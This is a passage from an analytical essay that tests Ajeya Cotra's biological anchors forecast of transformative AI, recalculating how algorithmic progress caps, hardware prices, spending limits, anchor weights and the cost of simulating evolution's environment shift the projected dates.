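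Raising the cap also doesn't change the date if progress is too slow to reach the cap before the crossing. With a three-year halving time, the crossing comes in 2046 with either a 3 OOM cap or no cap, because algorithmic progress totals only 2.6 OOM by then.

The medium-horizon median qualifies Cotra's remark to Filan that her results depend more on the rate of progress than on the cap. Lengthening the halving time from two years to three delays that median by less than three years, while lowering the cap from 3 OOM to 2 delays it by more than seven. Someone who doubles the speed of progress and sees little change might conclude that the forecast is robust to algorithmic progress, even though they haven't tested the cap.

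### What one more order of magnitude is worth

When the cap sets the date, raising it by an order of magnitude moves the crossing 1/g years earlier. The size of that shift depends on when the crossing happens, because g changes over time.

While budgets are doubling every two years, one more order of magnitude shifts the forecast date by 3.7 years. Once spending reaches the ceiling in 2042, the shift is 7.5 years, because nearly all further growth in compute must come from cheaper hardware. After hardware stops improving in 2078, compute grows only with GDP, and the shift is about 78 years.

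The first three rows of the table above fall in the middle stretch, where each additional OOM brings the date forward by 7.5 years. Raising the cap from 3 to 4 OOM crosses into another stretch and brings the date forward by 4.4 years if algorithms improve fast enough to use the extra OOM. With Cotra's two-year halving time, it brings the date forward by less than two years, because the rate date becomes the limit at 2042.

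An extra order of magnitude (OOM) has the same value whatever its source. For example, a task with a tenth of the horizon length lowers the requirement by 1 OOM, just as a higher cap does. The shorter horizon lowers it immediately, unlike the higher cap, so it also brings the rate date forward.

In this last stretch, the date is very sensitive to the compute requirement. If algorithms never improved, a requirement of 3e35 FLOP would become affordable in about 2074, only seven or eight years after the medium-horizon median. A requirement of 3e36 FLOP would become affordable in about 2110, and one of 3e37 not until nearly 2190. Physical compute reaches only about 2e36 FLOP by 2100, so an anchor that still requires more than that after all possible algorithmic progress can't be affordable this century.

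### How much the other trends matter

Spending has a limit that works much like the cap. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* extrapolated the growth in training costs and estimated that the first training run above $233 billion would happen in 2040, with a 90% confidence interval from 2033 to 2062. Cotra's projected spending passes the same figure in late 2040. The central estimates are close, but Epoch's interval is wide enough to include very different forecasts.

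Slower spending growth delays the medium-horizon date, but faster growth does not bring it forward. If spending passes $233 billion in 2033, the date stays at 2044, because the spending ceiling prevents budgets from growing further while the project waits for cheaper hardware. If spending passes that level only in 2062, the date moves to about 2051. Both dates assume a $1 billion run in 2025, as in Cotra's model, and her best-guess algorithmic progress.

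A faster fall in hardware prices would have more effect. According to Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar*, price-performance has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. If that doubling time held from 2025, instead of Cotra's 2.5 years, the medium-horizon median would become affordable in about 2040. However, price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as companies bought a new generation of chips, so these few years of data are weak evidence for a trend that has to last for decades.

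Cotra's model also projects prices, budgets and algorithms along fixed, independent trends, although each could affect the others. Karnofsky points out that AI systems that are not yet transformative could earn large amounts of money, or help researchers make computation cheaper and more efficient. Either would make larger systems more affordable, which could bring the date forward further.

Chip prices may have fallen partly because investment in chips kept growing, in which case the decline should slow when spending reaches its ceiling. If prices took five years to halve from 2042 onward, instead of two and a half, the medium-horizon crossing would move only from 2044 to 2045, because the remaining gap is small by then. Without algorithmic progress, it would move from 2066 to 2086. Faster algorithmic progress therefore makes the forecast less dependent on hardware trends in the second half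 of the century, because the crossing comes earlier.

### From one anchor to the full forecast

The hand calculation uses a single number for the medium-horizon anchor, but Cotra gives it a wide distribution. Horizon length alone ranges from 1,000 to a million subjective seconds, 1.5 orders of magnitude on either side of the median. With her best-guess algorithmic progress and everything else at its median, the short end becomes affordable in 2038 and the long end in 2055. Compared with the median horizon, the long end delays the date by about twice as much as the short end advances it, because physical compute grows more slowly after 2042.

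Model size adds to this spread. Cotra thought a transformative network could have from 1e13 to 1e17 parameters, and assumed that computation per subjective second and parameter count vary in the same way. A model ten times larger on both measures needs ten times the computation for each second of training experience and about six times as many data points. This raises the requirement by 1.8 OOM and moves the crossing from 2044 to 2057.

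By the same arithmetic, the lifetime median becomes affordable around 2028, the short-horizon median around 2035 and the genome median around 2042. The long-horizon median becomes affordable about two decades after the medium-horizon one, and the evolution anchor comes last.

Replacing each anchor's distribution with its median would put the median of the whole forecast in 2044. The published median is later, at 2052 in Epoch AI's summary and about 2055 in Karnofsky's.

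The spread within each anchor explains most of the difference. In 2044 a project can afford only half of the medium-horizon distribution, so that anchor contributes 15 percentage points instead of 30. Adding the three smaller anchors in full would only just bring the total to 50%, and much of the upper half of the genome anchor's distribution is still too expensive because its median became affordable only two years earlier. The cheapest part of the long-horizon distribution makes up some of the shortfall.

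The remaining gap then takes years to close, because by this point physical compute is growing by only 0.133 orders of magnitude a year and the algorithms for the medium-horizon anchor have stopped improving.

Changing one anchor's halving time or cap moves the overall median less than it moves that anchor's own date. The medium-horizon anchor has 30% of the weight, so moving all its dates earlier shifts less than a third of the probability. Changing the settings of every anchor at once moves the median much further.

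Neither version of the calculation lets the horizon length change over time. Cotra expected researchers to get better at training on short tasks as they built up infrastructure and experience, so she thought horizons of a few subjective minutes were more likely in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would raise the probability of short horizons over time. The medium- and short-horizon medians are about 3.5 OOM apart, so moving completely from one to the other would save more computation than all other algorithmic progress could under the medium-horizon cap. It would bring the crossing forward from 2044 to about 2035.

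## Why the largest anchors come within reach

Cotra allows 4 orders of magnitude (OOM) of algorithmic progress for the long-horizon neural network anchor and 5 for the evolution anchor, more than for any of the others. Even so, under her inputs, cheaper hardware does more than better algorithms to make these two anchors affordable. The evolution anchor also needs almost all of the combined gains from hardware, algorithms and higher spending.

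### Adding up the three trends

The largest training run that Cotra projects for 2025 uses 4e26 FLOP, which is 11.4 OOM short of the long-horizon anchor's median 2020 requirement and 14.4 OOM short of the evolution anchor's. The table shows how many OOM of each gap the trends can close by 2100, calculated from her inputs.

| | Long-horizon anchor | Evolution anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to close | 11.4 | 14.4 |
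| Cheaper hardware | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Larger budgets | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Algorithmic progress | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Margin in 2100 | +2.3 | +0.3 |
| Margin in 2100 without algorithmic progress | −1.7 | −4.7 |

In the model, a dollar buys 1e24 FLOP by 2100 and the spending ceiling is about $2.2 trillion, so physical compute is about 2e36 FLOP. That is about twice the evolution anchor's median of 1e36 FLOP, which includes the anchor's full 5 OOM of algorithmic progress. Without that progress, the median would be about 45,000 times the available compute.

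The timing is just as tight, because the evolution median becomes affordable in about 2078, within months of the date when hardware prices stop falling in the model. With a cap of 4.5 OOM instead of 5, it would not become affordable until about 2112, because by then physical compute grows only as fast as GDP. The long-horizon median has much more room. It becomes affordable in about 2063, and even with a cap of 2 OOM, half of what Cotra allows, it would be affordable by 2078.

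The long-horizon and evolution anchors have little influence on the model's median date. In 2052, the largest run is still 1.4 OOM short of the long-horizon median and 3.6 OOM short of the evolution median, so it reaches only the lower part of each distribution. The two anchors matter more for the 2100 forecast. The four smaller anchors carry 65% of the weight, or about 70% after the model redistributes part of the share it reserves for breakthroughs. At least 8 percentage points of the 78% probability by 2100 must therefore come from the two largest anchors.

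### What "mainly" could mean

Algorithmic progress closes about 35% of the gap for each of the two largest anchors, slightly less than the 38% it closes for the medium-horizon anchor, and is not the main contributor by this measure. Cotra's caps on algorithmic progress are higher for larger anchors, but the gaps are larger too, so the larger anchors don't depend more on algorithms in this sense.

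Without algorithmic progress, the medium-horizon median would come 22 years later, but the long-horizon median would not come until about 2229 and the evolution median until about 2460. This puts the two largest anchors out of reach this century, though the dates themselves have no value as forecasts because they assume centuries of 3% economic growth and no other changes.

Removing either of the other trends has the same effect. If the price of computation stayed at its 2025 level, the evolution median would be 6 OOM too expensive in 2100 and the long-horizon median 4 OOM. If the largest budget stayed at $1 billion, they would be 3 OOM and 1 OOM too expensive. Closing these gaps depends on algorithmic progress, hardware and spending, and losing hardware progress would leave the largest gaps.

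Cotra chose a separate amount of algorithmic progress for each anchor, but the hardware and spending forecasts apply equally to all six. With the medium-horizon anchor's cap of 3 OOM, the long-horizon median would become affordable in about 2070, seven years later than with its own cap. The evolution median would fall only to 1e38 FLOP and still be 1.7 OOM too expensive in 2100. It becomes affordable this century only because Cotra allowed it an extra 2 OOM, which was largely a guess.

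### How the balance changes over time

With a two-year halving time, algorithmic progress narrows the gap by 0.151 OOM a year. While budgets are also doubling every two years, the three trends together narrow it by 0.421 OOM a year, and algorithms account for 36% of that. After spending reaches its ceiling in 2042, the total falls to 0.284 OOM a year and the algorithmic share rises to 53%.

The long-horizon anchor reaches its cap on algorithmic progress in about 2047 and the evolution anchor in about 2053, after which algorithms contribute nothing. The evolution anchor's median comes another 25 years later. Over those years physical compute grows by 3.3 orders of magnitude, 2.9 of them from cheaper hardware. Cotra's own curve levels off gradually, but even there hardware provides nearly all the gains in the final decades.

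Algorithms reach their caps long before the crossings, so the halving time hardly affects either date. A halving time of three years instead of two would leave both unchanged. The long-horizon date would move later only if the halving time exceeded about 3.2 years, and the evolution date only if it exceeded about 3.5. Faster progress would not bring either date forward unless the caps also rose.

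### Nostalgebraist's objection about Moore's law

Nostalgebraist, the blogger who criticised how Cotra had divided her time, also thought that the model mostly restated the assumption that the price of computation will keep falling, a trend loosely called Moore's law. If the price falls for long enough, some project can eventually afford any amount of computation, even enough to rerun hundreds of millions of years of evolution. On this view, the anchors contribute little, because the conclusion follows from the price trend.

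He supported the argument by changing the hardware forecast in Cotra's spreadsheet and recording the resulting probability of affordable TAI by 2100. These figures come from later readers' quotations of his post. With Cotra's own forecast, in which computation becomes about 8.6 million times cheaper, the probability is 78%. It falls to 66% if computation becomes only about 86,000 times cheaper, to 52% if it becomes about 860 times cheaper, and to 34% if it never gets any cheaper.

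The rise in probability from 34% to 52% in the last step is the difference between no hardware improvement and an 860-fold one, or nearly 3 OOM. Some readers attributed it to a sixfold improvement, which would suggest that something was wrong with the model. Across the whole range, each OOM of cheaper hardware adds 6 or 7 percentage points, about what one would expect from a model that spreads its probability over some 20 OOM of possible requirements.

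The figures still support part of his argument. Without cheaper hardware, the 2100 probability falls from 78% to 34%. When Cotra removed steady algorithmic progress during her interview with Filan, the probability fell only to 60%. Over the whole century, then, the forecast depends more on hardware than on algorithms.

In a passage that Alexander quotes in his Astral Codex Ten retrospective, Nostalgebraist attributed the 34% to algorithmic progress alone, but the figure must also reflect growing budgets. A $1 billion run at 2025 prices buys 4e26 FLOP, and even after algorithmic progress has reached its cap for every anchor, only the lifetime anchor's median is below that. The lifetime anchor has 5% of the weight, so a fixed budget could not produce a probability anywhere near 34%. At the 2100 spending ceiling, the same prices would buy about 9e29 FLOP, which is also enough for the short-horizon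 median and a good part of the genome and medium-horizon distributions.

Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions. Cotra also had to assume that a meteor would not hit the Earth first, but nobody calls her model a restatement of that assumption. If hardware keeps improving, the model is still useful for estimating when the computation will be affordable. He added that AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption about hardware turned out not to matter much.

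His reply works well for the smaller anchors. The medium-horizon median needs hardware to get only 2.3 OOM cheaper after 2025, and its date is about 35 years before the model's hardware limit. The reply works less well for the evolution anchor, which needs 6.3 of the 6.4 OOM that Cotra allows, so its conclusion depends largely on the hardware forecast. The meteor comparison also understates the problem, because a meteor strike is very unlikely, whereas many people expect chips to stop improving well before the 2070s.

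A reader responding to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* gave one reason to doubt such a long trend. The cost of a chip factory doubles roughly every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A factory that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC opened in 2020 cost $17 billion, when world GDP was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year by about 2080. Some of the past fall in prices may therefore reflect a growing share of the economy going into chipmaking, and that share can't grow indefinitely.

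By the same arithmetic, a factory would cost about 0.7% of world GDP in 2044, when the medium-horizon median becomes affordable, about 10% in 2063, the long-horizon date, and close to 90% in 2078, the evolution date. These figures don't establish when prices would stop falling, because an expensive factory can also produce much more computing power. But if prices stopped falling even ten years sooner than Cotra assumes, in 2068, the evolution median would be 0.9 OOM too expensive in 2100, though the long-horizon median would be unaffected.

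### The cost of simulating an environment

Cotra's estimate for the evolution anchor counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but leaves out their environment. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, pointed out in 2022 that rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating some version of that environment. If this takes a lot of computation, the anchor is too low and can't serve as an upper bound on the computation TAI might need.

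Cotra's report assumes that nearly all the computation in training goes to running the model and almost none to running its environment. This is clearly true of a model that learns from text, images or video, because reading the data takes very little computation compared with processing it. She also thought that some abstract mathematical environments could take little computation to run and still be rich enough to train a very capable model.

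She was less sure about models that learn in a detailed simulated world. As she understood it, video game agents used roughly as much computation as the games themselves. Those agents still played far from perfectly, so she expected larger models to keep improving in the same games, which meant the computation for the environment would not grow faster than the computation for the model.

One defender of the anchor answered Sempere with a calculation. By Cotra's figures, animals' nervous systems use 1e25 FLOP for every second of evolution. Adding 4e24 FLOP per second to simulate the environment would raise the total only from 1e41 to 1.4e41 FLOP, a negligible change for an estimate this uncertain. Spread over the Earth's surface of about 5e14 square metres, the added computation would provide nearly 1e12 FLOP per second for every 100 square metres. The defender thought this was about the power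 of a high-end graphics card and probably enough for detailed physics.

This might be enough for the terrain, but not for the animals' own surroundings. Divided among 1e21 animals, most of them about as simple as a nematode worm, the budget is only 4,000 FLOP per second each. Simulating every animal's surroundings at 1e11 FLOP per second would raise the total to 1e48 FLOP. The defender thought worms probably didn't need this much, and that a simulation could use a smaller planet and concentrate its computation where the animals were. Sempere agreed that this might save computation but worried about keeping such a world consistent.

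The objection becomes much stronger when combined with algorithmic progress. Cotra's halving times come mainly from research on image classifiers, and there is no obvious reason why methods for training neural networks should make it cheaper to simulate rivers or predators. If only the cost of the nervous systems falls, the environment soon dominates the total:

Requirement after progress = (cost of nervous systems) / 10^5 + (cost of environment)

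With the defender's own numbers, 5 OOM of algorithmic progress reduces the first term from 1e41 to 1e36 FLOP, but the second term, the environment, which at first added only 40%, stays at 4e40. The evolution median would then be 4.3 OOM out of reach in 2100, nearly as far as with no algorithmic progress. For the environment to remain a small share of the total at the end of the century, simulating it would have to take less than about 1e20 FLOP per simulated second, or 200,000 for each square metre of the Earth.

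This is the worst case, because some algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed for both the environment and the nervous systems. A learner that needs a tenth of the experience also needs a tenth of the simulated time, which cuts both by a factor of ten. Only improvements that reduce the compute per second of the model's activity leave the environment's compute unchanged. If 3 of the 5 OOM came from needing less experience and 2 from using less compute per second, the environment would take 4e37 FLOP instead of 4e40, and the median would be 1.3 OOM too expensive in 2100.

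Better simulation methods could also reduce the compute needed to run the environment, or the environment might never have to be realistic. An AI could play fairly simple games that take little compute to run, often against copies of itself, for a very long time. In that case the 5 OOM cap could be reasonable. But Cotra's evidence for algorithmic progress has no bearing on the compute needed for simulation, so her cap is safest for someone who already believes that a simple environment like this would be enough.

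A project that could afford the total computation might still be unable to finish the training run. Evolution happened largely in sequence, since each generation had to live before the next could be born, and simulations of interacting animals are hard to split across computers. The defender accepted that rerunning evolution might take decades. Cotra's model counts FLOP but not elapsed time.

### A review of the evolution anchor

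In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected criticisms of this anchor and estimated how much each would change it. They spent about three hours searching for criticisms during a two-month, part-time project in a 2023 mentorship programme, so their list is a useful sample but not a complete survey.

They had originally planned to extend Sempere's argument. They spent about five hours trying to estimate the compute needed to simulate Earth's history from the compute used by present-day simulations, but could not tell how it would grow with the number of interactions. They then spent about 15 hours on his other suggestion, to find the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve and calculate the compute needed to run it. This failed for a more basic reason. The estimate for a smaller world with fewer animals depends on a guess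 about what evolution could have managed with rather than on what it took, and the anchor was supposed to replace such guesses.

They report Sempere's own estimate for the environment as 5e27 to at least 4e29 FLOP. Both figures are far below Cotra's 1e41 and the 1e36 that remains after algorithmic progress, so an environment requiring that much compute would add almost nothing to either total. However, his upper figure is only a minimum, so the environment could require more.

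Other critics arrived at much larger numbers. A blogger called meanderingmoose considered a simulation of the whole Earth at the level of molecules, which would take 1e60 FLOP. Ege Erdil started from the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun and converted it into computation at the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows a computation to use. This gave 1e45. (Alexander's retrospective prints 1e45 as the evolution anchor itself, apparently by mistake.)

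Erdil also raised the anthropic objection that, because we could only observe a planet where intelligence evolved, Earth may have been unusually quick or lucky. A typical attempt to evolve intelligence would then take more computation than Earth's did. Ahuja and Schmidt put the effect at up to 6 orders of magnitude.

Ahuja and Schmidt kept Erdil's starting point but replaced the theoretical limit, because living things use energy much less efficiently than that limit allows. Converting the energy at the human brain's rate gave 6e40 FLOP, and using the whole human body's rate gave 2e40. They regard both as conservative upper bounds, since most organisms probably turn energy into computation less efficiently than people do.

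The table applies Cotra's 5 OOM cap and her hardware and spending forecasts to each figure. The last two columns are calculations that do not come from the review.

| Basis of the estimate | 2020 requirement (FLOP) | After 5 OOM of progress | Result in Cotra's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy at the human body's efficiency | 2e40 | 2e35 | Affordable in about 2072 |
| Energy at the human brain's efficiency | 6e40 | 6e35 | Affordable in about 2076 |
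| Cotra's count of nervous systems | 1e41 | 1e36 | Affordable in about 2078 |
| Energy at the Landauer limit | 1e45 | 1e40 | 3.7 OOM too expensive in 2100 |
| Anthropic correction, upper end | 1e47 | 1e42 | 5.7 OOM too expensive in 2100 |
| Molecular simulation of the Earth | 1e60 | 1e55 | 18.7 OOM too expensive in 2100 |

The lower estimates bring the date forward by at most six years, while each of the higher ones pushes it past the end of the century. Much of this asymmetry comes from the thin margin in Cotra's model. The largest estimates also assume that developers would have to reproduce far more of the natural world than seems necessary, since nobody has shown that intelligence depends on the position of every molecule.

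The two lower estimates limit how much computing living things could have done with the available energy, but they don't settle the environment question. The computation needed to simulate their surroundings on a digital computer is a different quantity, and a river does no computation that could be converted in this way. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish between what evolution took and what people would need to imitate it, and they note that the critics don't make this distinction explicit.

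Their list gives no figure for two other criticisms. Jennifer Lin argued that rerunning evolution would also require computation to search through possible brain designs and to connect those brains to simulated bodies with senses and limbs. Given the state of virtual reality, she didn't think the environment would be a technological obstacle, but she thought it could account for a large fraction of the computation. Hobbhahn made the opposite criticism. He considers evolution such an inefficient search that he would reduce the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%.

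In Cotra's model, about half of the evolution anchor's distribution is affordable by 2100, so the anchor contributes roughly 5 percentage points to the 78% probability by that date. Pushing the anchor entirely beyond the century would reduce that probability to about 73% and barely change the median date. This is why several people who rely on the model regard the environment question as unimportant.

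A few extra orders of magnitude matter more to someone who uses the evolution anchor as a bound, arguing that even a sceptic should accept a good chance of TAI this century because developers will be able to afford as much computation as evolution used. Ahuja and Schmidt note that sceptics are most likely to favour estimates near the high end of the range. For them, the extra computation could delay the forecast date by decades or centuries.

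Karnofsky, who defends the report as a way to set bounds, doesn't expect anyone to carry out such a run. On his blog, Cold Takes, he describes AI systems that gradually take on broader tasks as data, funding and design improve, until some combination of them can automate enough scientific work to be transformative. In that scenario, no single system would have to learn the hardest tasks through blind trial and error, and nobody would have to simulate evolution's environment.

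## The report's conservative and aggressive settings

Cotra's best guess was 2050, and she also gave a "most aggressive plausible median" of about 2040 and a "most conservative plausible median" of about 2090. The conservative median is about 40 years later than the best guess, while the aggressive one is only about 10 years earlier.

*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (Grilo and Holm, 2022) quotes these figures from Part 4 of Cotra's report, along with her probabilities for two dates.

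| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of TAI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |
| Probability of TAI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

An early summary of the draft gives 2080 for the conservative median, perhaps because Cotra was still changing her numbers. Grilo and Holm quote the results without the inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* mentions one conservative input, a largest training run of $300 million in 2025 instead of $1 billion. The summaries don't list the other conservative inputs, so the breakdown below uses test values that are not Cotra's.

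### What the settings represent

Cotra wrote that probabilities from 2% to 45% for 2036 "could potentially be defensible". For 2100, she could see herself arriving at anything from 60% to 90%, though she held this view more tentatively than her view about the median. The conservative and aggressive settings therefore show how far she thought a reasonable person could move the answer. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, which had been at the edge of her plausible range for it two years earlier.

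Peter Wildeford, commenting on Grilo and Holm's post, pointed out that the range from 2040 to 2090 is not a formal confidence interval. Cotra never said how likely the right median was to fall within it, so the midpoint has no special significance. The XPT comparison uses "conservative" and "aggressive" more strictly, for inputs at the two ends of forecasters' 90% ranges.

The gap between the medians is also much narrower than the uncertainty within the best guess, which gives a 10% chance by 2031 and about a 22% chance of after 2100 or never. The probabilities for 2036 and 2100 don't determine the median. Grilo and Holm fitted a lognormal curve through Cotra's best-guess values for those two years and got 40% by 2060. Her own curve has passed 50% by then because it climbs steeply while budgets are doubling and flattens afterwards.

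### Rebuilding the forecast

Finding out which inputs separate the settings requires the whole curve, because a single anchor's median date ignores the weights. Six simplified distributions come close to Cotra's result. For each anchor, let d be the gap in OOM between physical compute and the anchor's median requirement in a given year, after algorithmic progress. The share of the anchor's distribution that a project can afford is then:

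p = Φ(d / 2.5) when d is negative, and Φ(d / 5) when d is positive

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 50% at zero. The two widths make requirements far above an anchor's median more likely than requirements equally far below it. This roughly fits Cotra's correction, which removed probability from the lowest values. The forecast is the weighted sum of the six shares. The 10% assigned to requirements above every anchor falls linearly to 3% by 2100.

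The widths were chosen to match the published best guess. The rebuilt curve gives 8% by 2030, 21% by 2036, 48% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2051. The published values are about 8%, 18%, 46 or 47% and 78%, with a median of 2052. The curve also does reasonably well on a test not used to choose the widths. Without algorithmic progress, it gives 10% by 2036 and 57% by 2100, compared with 12% and 60% when Cotra ran the same test for Filan.

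The next table lists test values above and below the best guess. The results in its last three rows, and any dates in the rest of this section without a named source, are calculated from the rebuilt curve.

| Input | Conservative test | Best guess | Aggressive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time of the requirement | 3 to 5.25 years | 2 to 3.5 years | 16 months |
| Cap | 1 to 4 OOM | 2 to 5 OOM | 3 to 6 OOM |
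| Price of computation halves every | 3.5 years | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| Largest run in 2025 | $300 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Spending ceiling (share of GDP) | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Weight on lifetime anchor | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Weight on short-horizon anchor | 0% | 20% | 35% |
| Weight on genome anchor | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on medium-horizon anchor | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Weight on long-horizon anchor | 35% | 15% | 0% |
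| Weight on evolution anchor | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| Probability by 2036 | 2% | 21% | 52% |
| Median year | 2089 | 2051 | 2036 |
| Probability by 2100 | 59% | 78% | 91% |

The conservative test lengthens each anchor's halving time by 50% and lowers each cap by one order of magnitude. The aggressive test applies the ImageNet halving time to every anchor and raises each cap by one order of magnitude.

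The hardware values come from Cotra's discussion, which the XPT comparison quotes. Prices had recently been halving about every 3.5 years, but a technical adviser told her that a new chip released in 2020 better fit a halving time of 2 to 2.5 years. She thought her hardware forecast was most solid until about 2040 and "substantially more murky" after that.

Cotra noted that the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% of one year's US GDP over its four peak years, and the Manhattan Project about 1.7% over five years. With a spending ceiling of 3% of GDP, one training run could cost nearly as much as Apollo did in those peak years. The lower ceiling of 0.3% corresponds to a project that costs 1% of GDP in total and spends about a third of that on its final run. Cotra guessed that a whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final run.

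The conservative test gives the lifetime anchor's 5% to the evolution anchor and the short-horizon anchor's 20% to the long-horizon anchor, and the aggressive test does the reverse. The aggressive version has some support. Karnofsky knows AI researchers who think the report underrates its more aggressive anchors, and he says some of the report's technical reviewers expected the most important tasks to be cheaper to train on than Cotra assumed.

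The conservative test's results are within a year and a percentage point of all three of Cotra's conservative figures. Its inputs may still differ from hers, because a larger change in one could make up for a smaller change in another. The aggressive test goes further than she did.

Cotra's aggressive figures are also hard to fit on a single curve. In the aggressive test, the probability rises by about four percentage points a year in the mid-2030s, so a curve at 45% in 2036 would pass 50% within two years, not in 2040. She may have rounded the figures or judged each one separately.

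### How much each input explains

An input's effect depends on which other inputs have changed, so the table shows it in two ways. "Alone" is the shift when only that input changes from the best guess. "Last" is the further shift when that input changes after the other three.

| Input | Conservative, alone (years later) | Conservative, last | Aggressive, alone (years earlier) | Aggressive, last |
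|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving times and caps | 7 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Spending | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Hardware prices | 8 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Anchor weights | 10 | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| All four together | 37 | | 16 | |

When the two measures are averaged, algorithmic progress accounts for about a quarter of the 53 years between the two test medians. The weights account for nearly 40%, hardware prices for a little over a quarter, and spending for about a tenth. The weights, which have the largest effect on both sides, describe beliefs about what TAI requires rather than a trend measurable year by year.

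These shares depend on how far each input moves. Lowering every cap by 2 OOM instead of 1 would delay the median by 14 years instead of 7. Even with no algorithmic progress, the median is 2074, so Cotra's conservative setting, which has a median of 2090, must change inputs other than the halving time and cap.

Optimistic assumptions about algorithms alone can bring the median forecast to about her aggressive one. With the ImageNet halving time and no caps, the median falls to 2041, with the weights, hardware and spending at their best-guess values. Changing only the weights can have the same effect, since moving 25 percentage points from the two largest anchors to the two smallest gives a median of 2040.

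One order of magnitude takes about ten years to make up in the second half of the century under the conservative trends, but less than four while budgets are doubling. The combined effect of the four conservative changes is therefore larger than the sum of their separate effects, while that of the four aggressive changes is smaller. This partly explains why the conservative median is so much further from the best guess than the aggressive median is.

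### The cap matters more than the halving time

Within algorithmic progress, the caps affect the overall median more than the halving times do. Lengthening every halving time by half delays the median by two years. Lowering every cap by one order of magnitude delays it by seven years, and making both changes delays it no further.

Faster progress has almost no effect by itself. If every anchor improves at the ImageNet rate but the caps stay where Cotra put them, the median remains 2051. Raising the caps without changing the halving times brings the median forward by about four years, and changing both brings it forward by seven. The medium-horizon anchor alone follows the same pattern.

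The XPT comparison quotes only one conservative input, a project budget of $300 million in 2025, and it does not change the median. If the budget doubles every two years, it still reaches 1% of GDP in about 2046, which is four years later than in the best guess but before the median year. The smaller starting budget lowers only the early probabilities, for example from 21% to 17% by 2036.

The same holds for a discrepancy over Cotra's best-guess doubling time for spending. The XPT comparison gives 2.5 years, which she confirmed, but her own reasoning has spending rise from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040, which she described as a doubling time of about two years. With a 2.5-year doubling time, spending would reach the ceiling in about 2047, still before the median.

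### Which anchors decide the median

The best-guess weights, added from the smallest anchor to the largest, reach half of the total weight within the medium-horizon anchor. The same is true of the slightly different weights that Epoch AI gives.

In the aggressive test, the total reaches 50% at the short-horizon anchor. In the conservative test, it is 40% after the medium-horizon anchor and 75% after the long-horizon one. The next table shows how many percentage points each anchor contributes to the probability in each median year. The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

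| Anchor | Conservative test, 2089 | Best guess, 2051 | Aggressive test, 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| Short-horizon | 0 | 16 | 23 |
| Genome | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Medium-horizon | 22 | 18 | 11 |
| Long-horizon | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Evolution | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The short-horizon anchor determines the aggressive median. Together with the lifetime anchor, it supplies 36 of the 52 points. The lifetime anchor affects the earliest years more than the median date. Its median requirement becomes affordable in about 2025 under the aggressive trends, so by 2036 it has already contributed most of its probability. It could determine the median only if it had about half the weight.

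By its 2089 median, the conservative forecast depends mainly on the long-horizon anchor, which provides more than half of the increase around that year. That anchor's own median requirement becomes affordable in 2091. The medium-horizon anchor supplies the most points in the table, but most of them arrived much earlier.

The conservative median then depends on that anchor's cap on algorithmic progress. It would be 2084 with a cap of 4 OOM instead of 3, and 2094 with a cap of 2 OOM. In the best guess, raising or lowering the medium-horizon cap by 1 OOM moves the overall median by only about two years, because the probability is still rising on several anchors at once.

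The evolution anchor never determines the median in these tests. It contributes 3 points in 2089 and would determine the median only if someone put most of the weight on the long-horizon and evolution anchors and on requirements beyond them.

### Keeping only the central anchor

Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that disputes about the stranger anchors hardly matter, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and using only the medium-horizon anchor would give almost the same estimates.

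This is close to true for the best-guess median. Giving the medium-horizon anchor the full 90%, and leaving the remaining 10% for requirements above every anchor, moves the median from 2051 to 2048 and raises the probability by 2100 only from 78% to 81%.

The probabilities for early years change much more, falling from 8% to 2% by 2030 and from 21% to 15% by 2036, because the two smallest anchors account for most of the chance of an early date. Alexander complained that the model gave too low a probability to timelines as short as those people now expect, and keeping only the central anchor would have lowered that probability further.

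The cancelling also depends on Cotra's weights being roughly balanced around the middle. Under the conservative trends, the medium-horizon anchor alone gives a median of 2069, twenty years earlier than the full conservative test. Under the aggressive trends, it gives 2040, four years later than the full aggressive test. Someone who accepts Cotra's weights can ignore the outer anchors when estimating the median, but choosing between the conservative and aggressive settings is largely a choice about those anchors.

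### The range as a bound

Karnofsky puts numbers on the bounds he draws from the report. He estimates the probability of TAI by 2036 at 10% or more, and has trouble understanding anyone who goes below 10% or above 50%. His estimate for 2060 is 50%, though he could sympathise with anything from 25% to 75%. His estimate for 2100 is two in three, with a range from one in three to about 90%.

He would be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would translate that into a probability of 60 to 65%, but he lowers it to 50% here because he thinks a claim this dramatic carries a burden of proof.

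His limits only partly overlap with Cotra's settings. Her conservative 2% for 2036 is below his minimum, because he thinks the model understates the chance of an early date by leaving out the effect of AI profits on further research. For 2100 he accepts a probability as low as one in three, while her lowest figure is 60%. Her model counts only computation, but he also allows for obstacles such as finding suitable training data and environments.

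This kind of range suits Karnofsky's purpose of deciding how seriously to take the possibility that TAI arrives this century. Even under Cotra's most conservative setting, that is more likely than not, assuming that enough computation is sufficient to produce TAI. The range is much less useful to someone who has to choose between preparing for 2040 and 2090.

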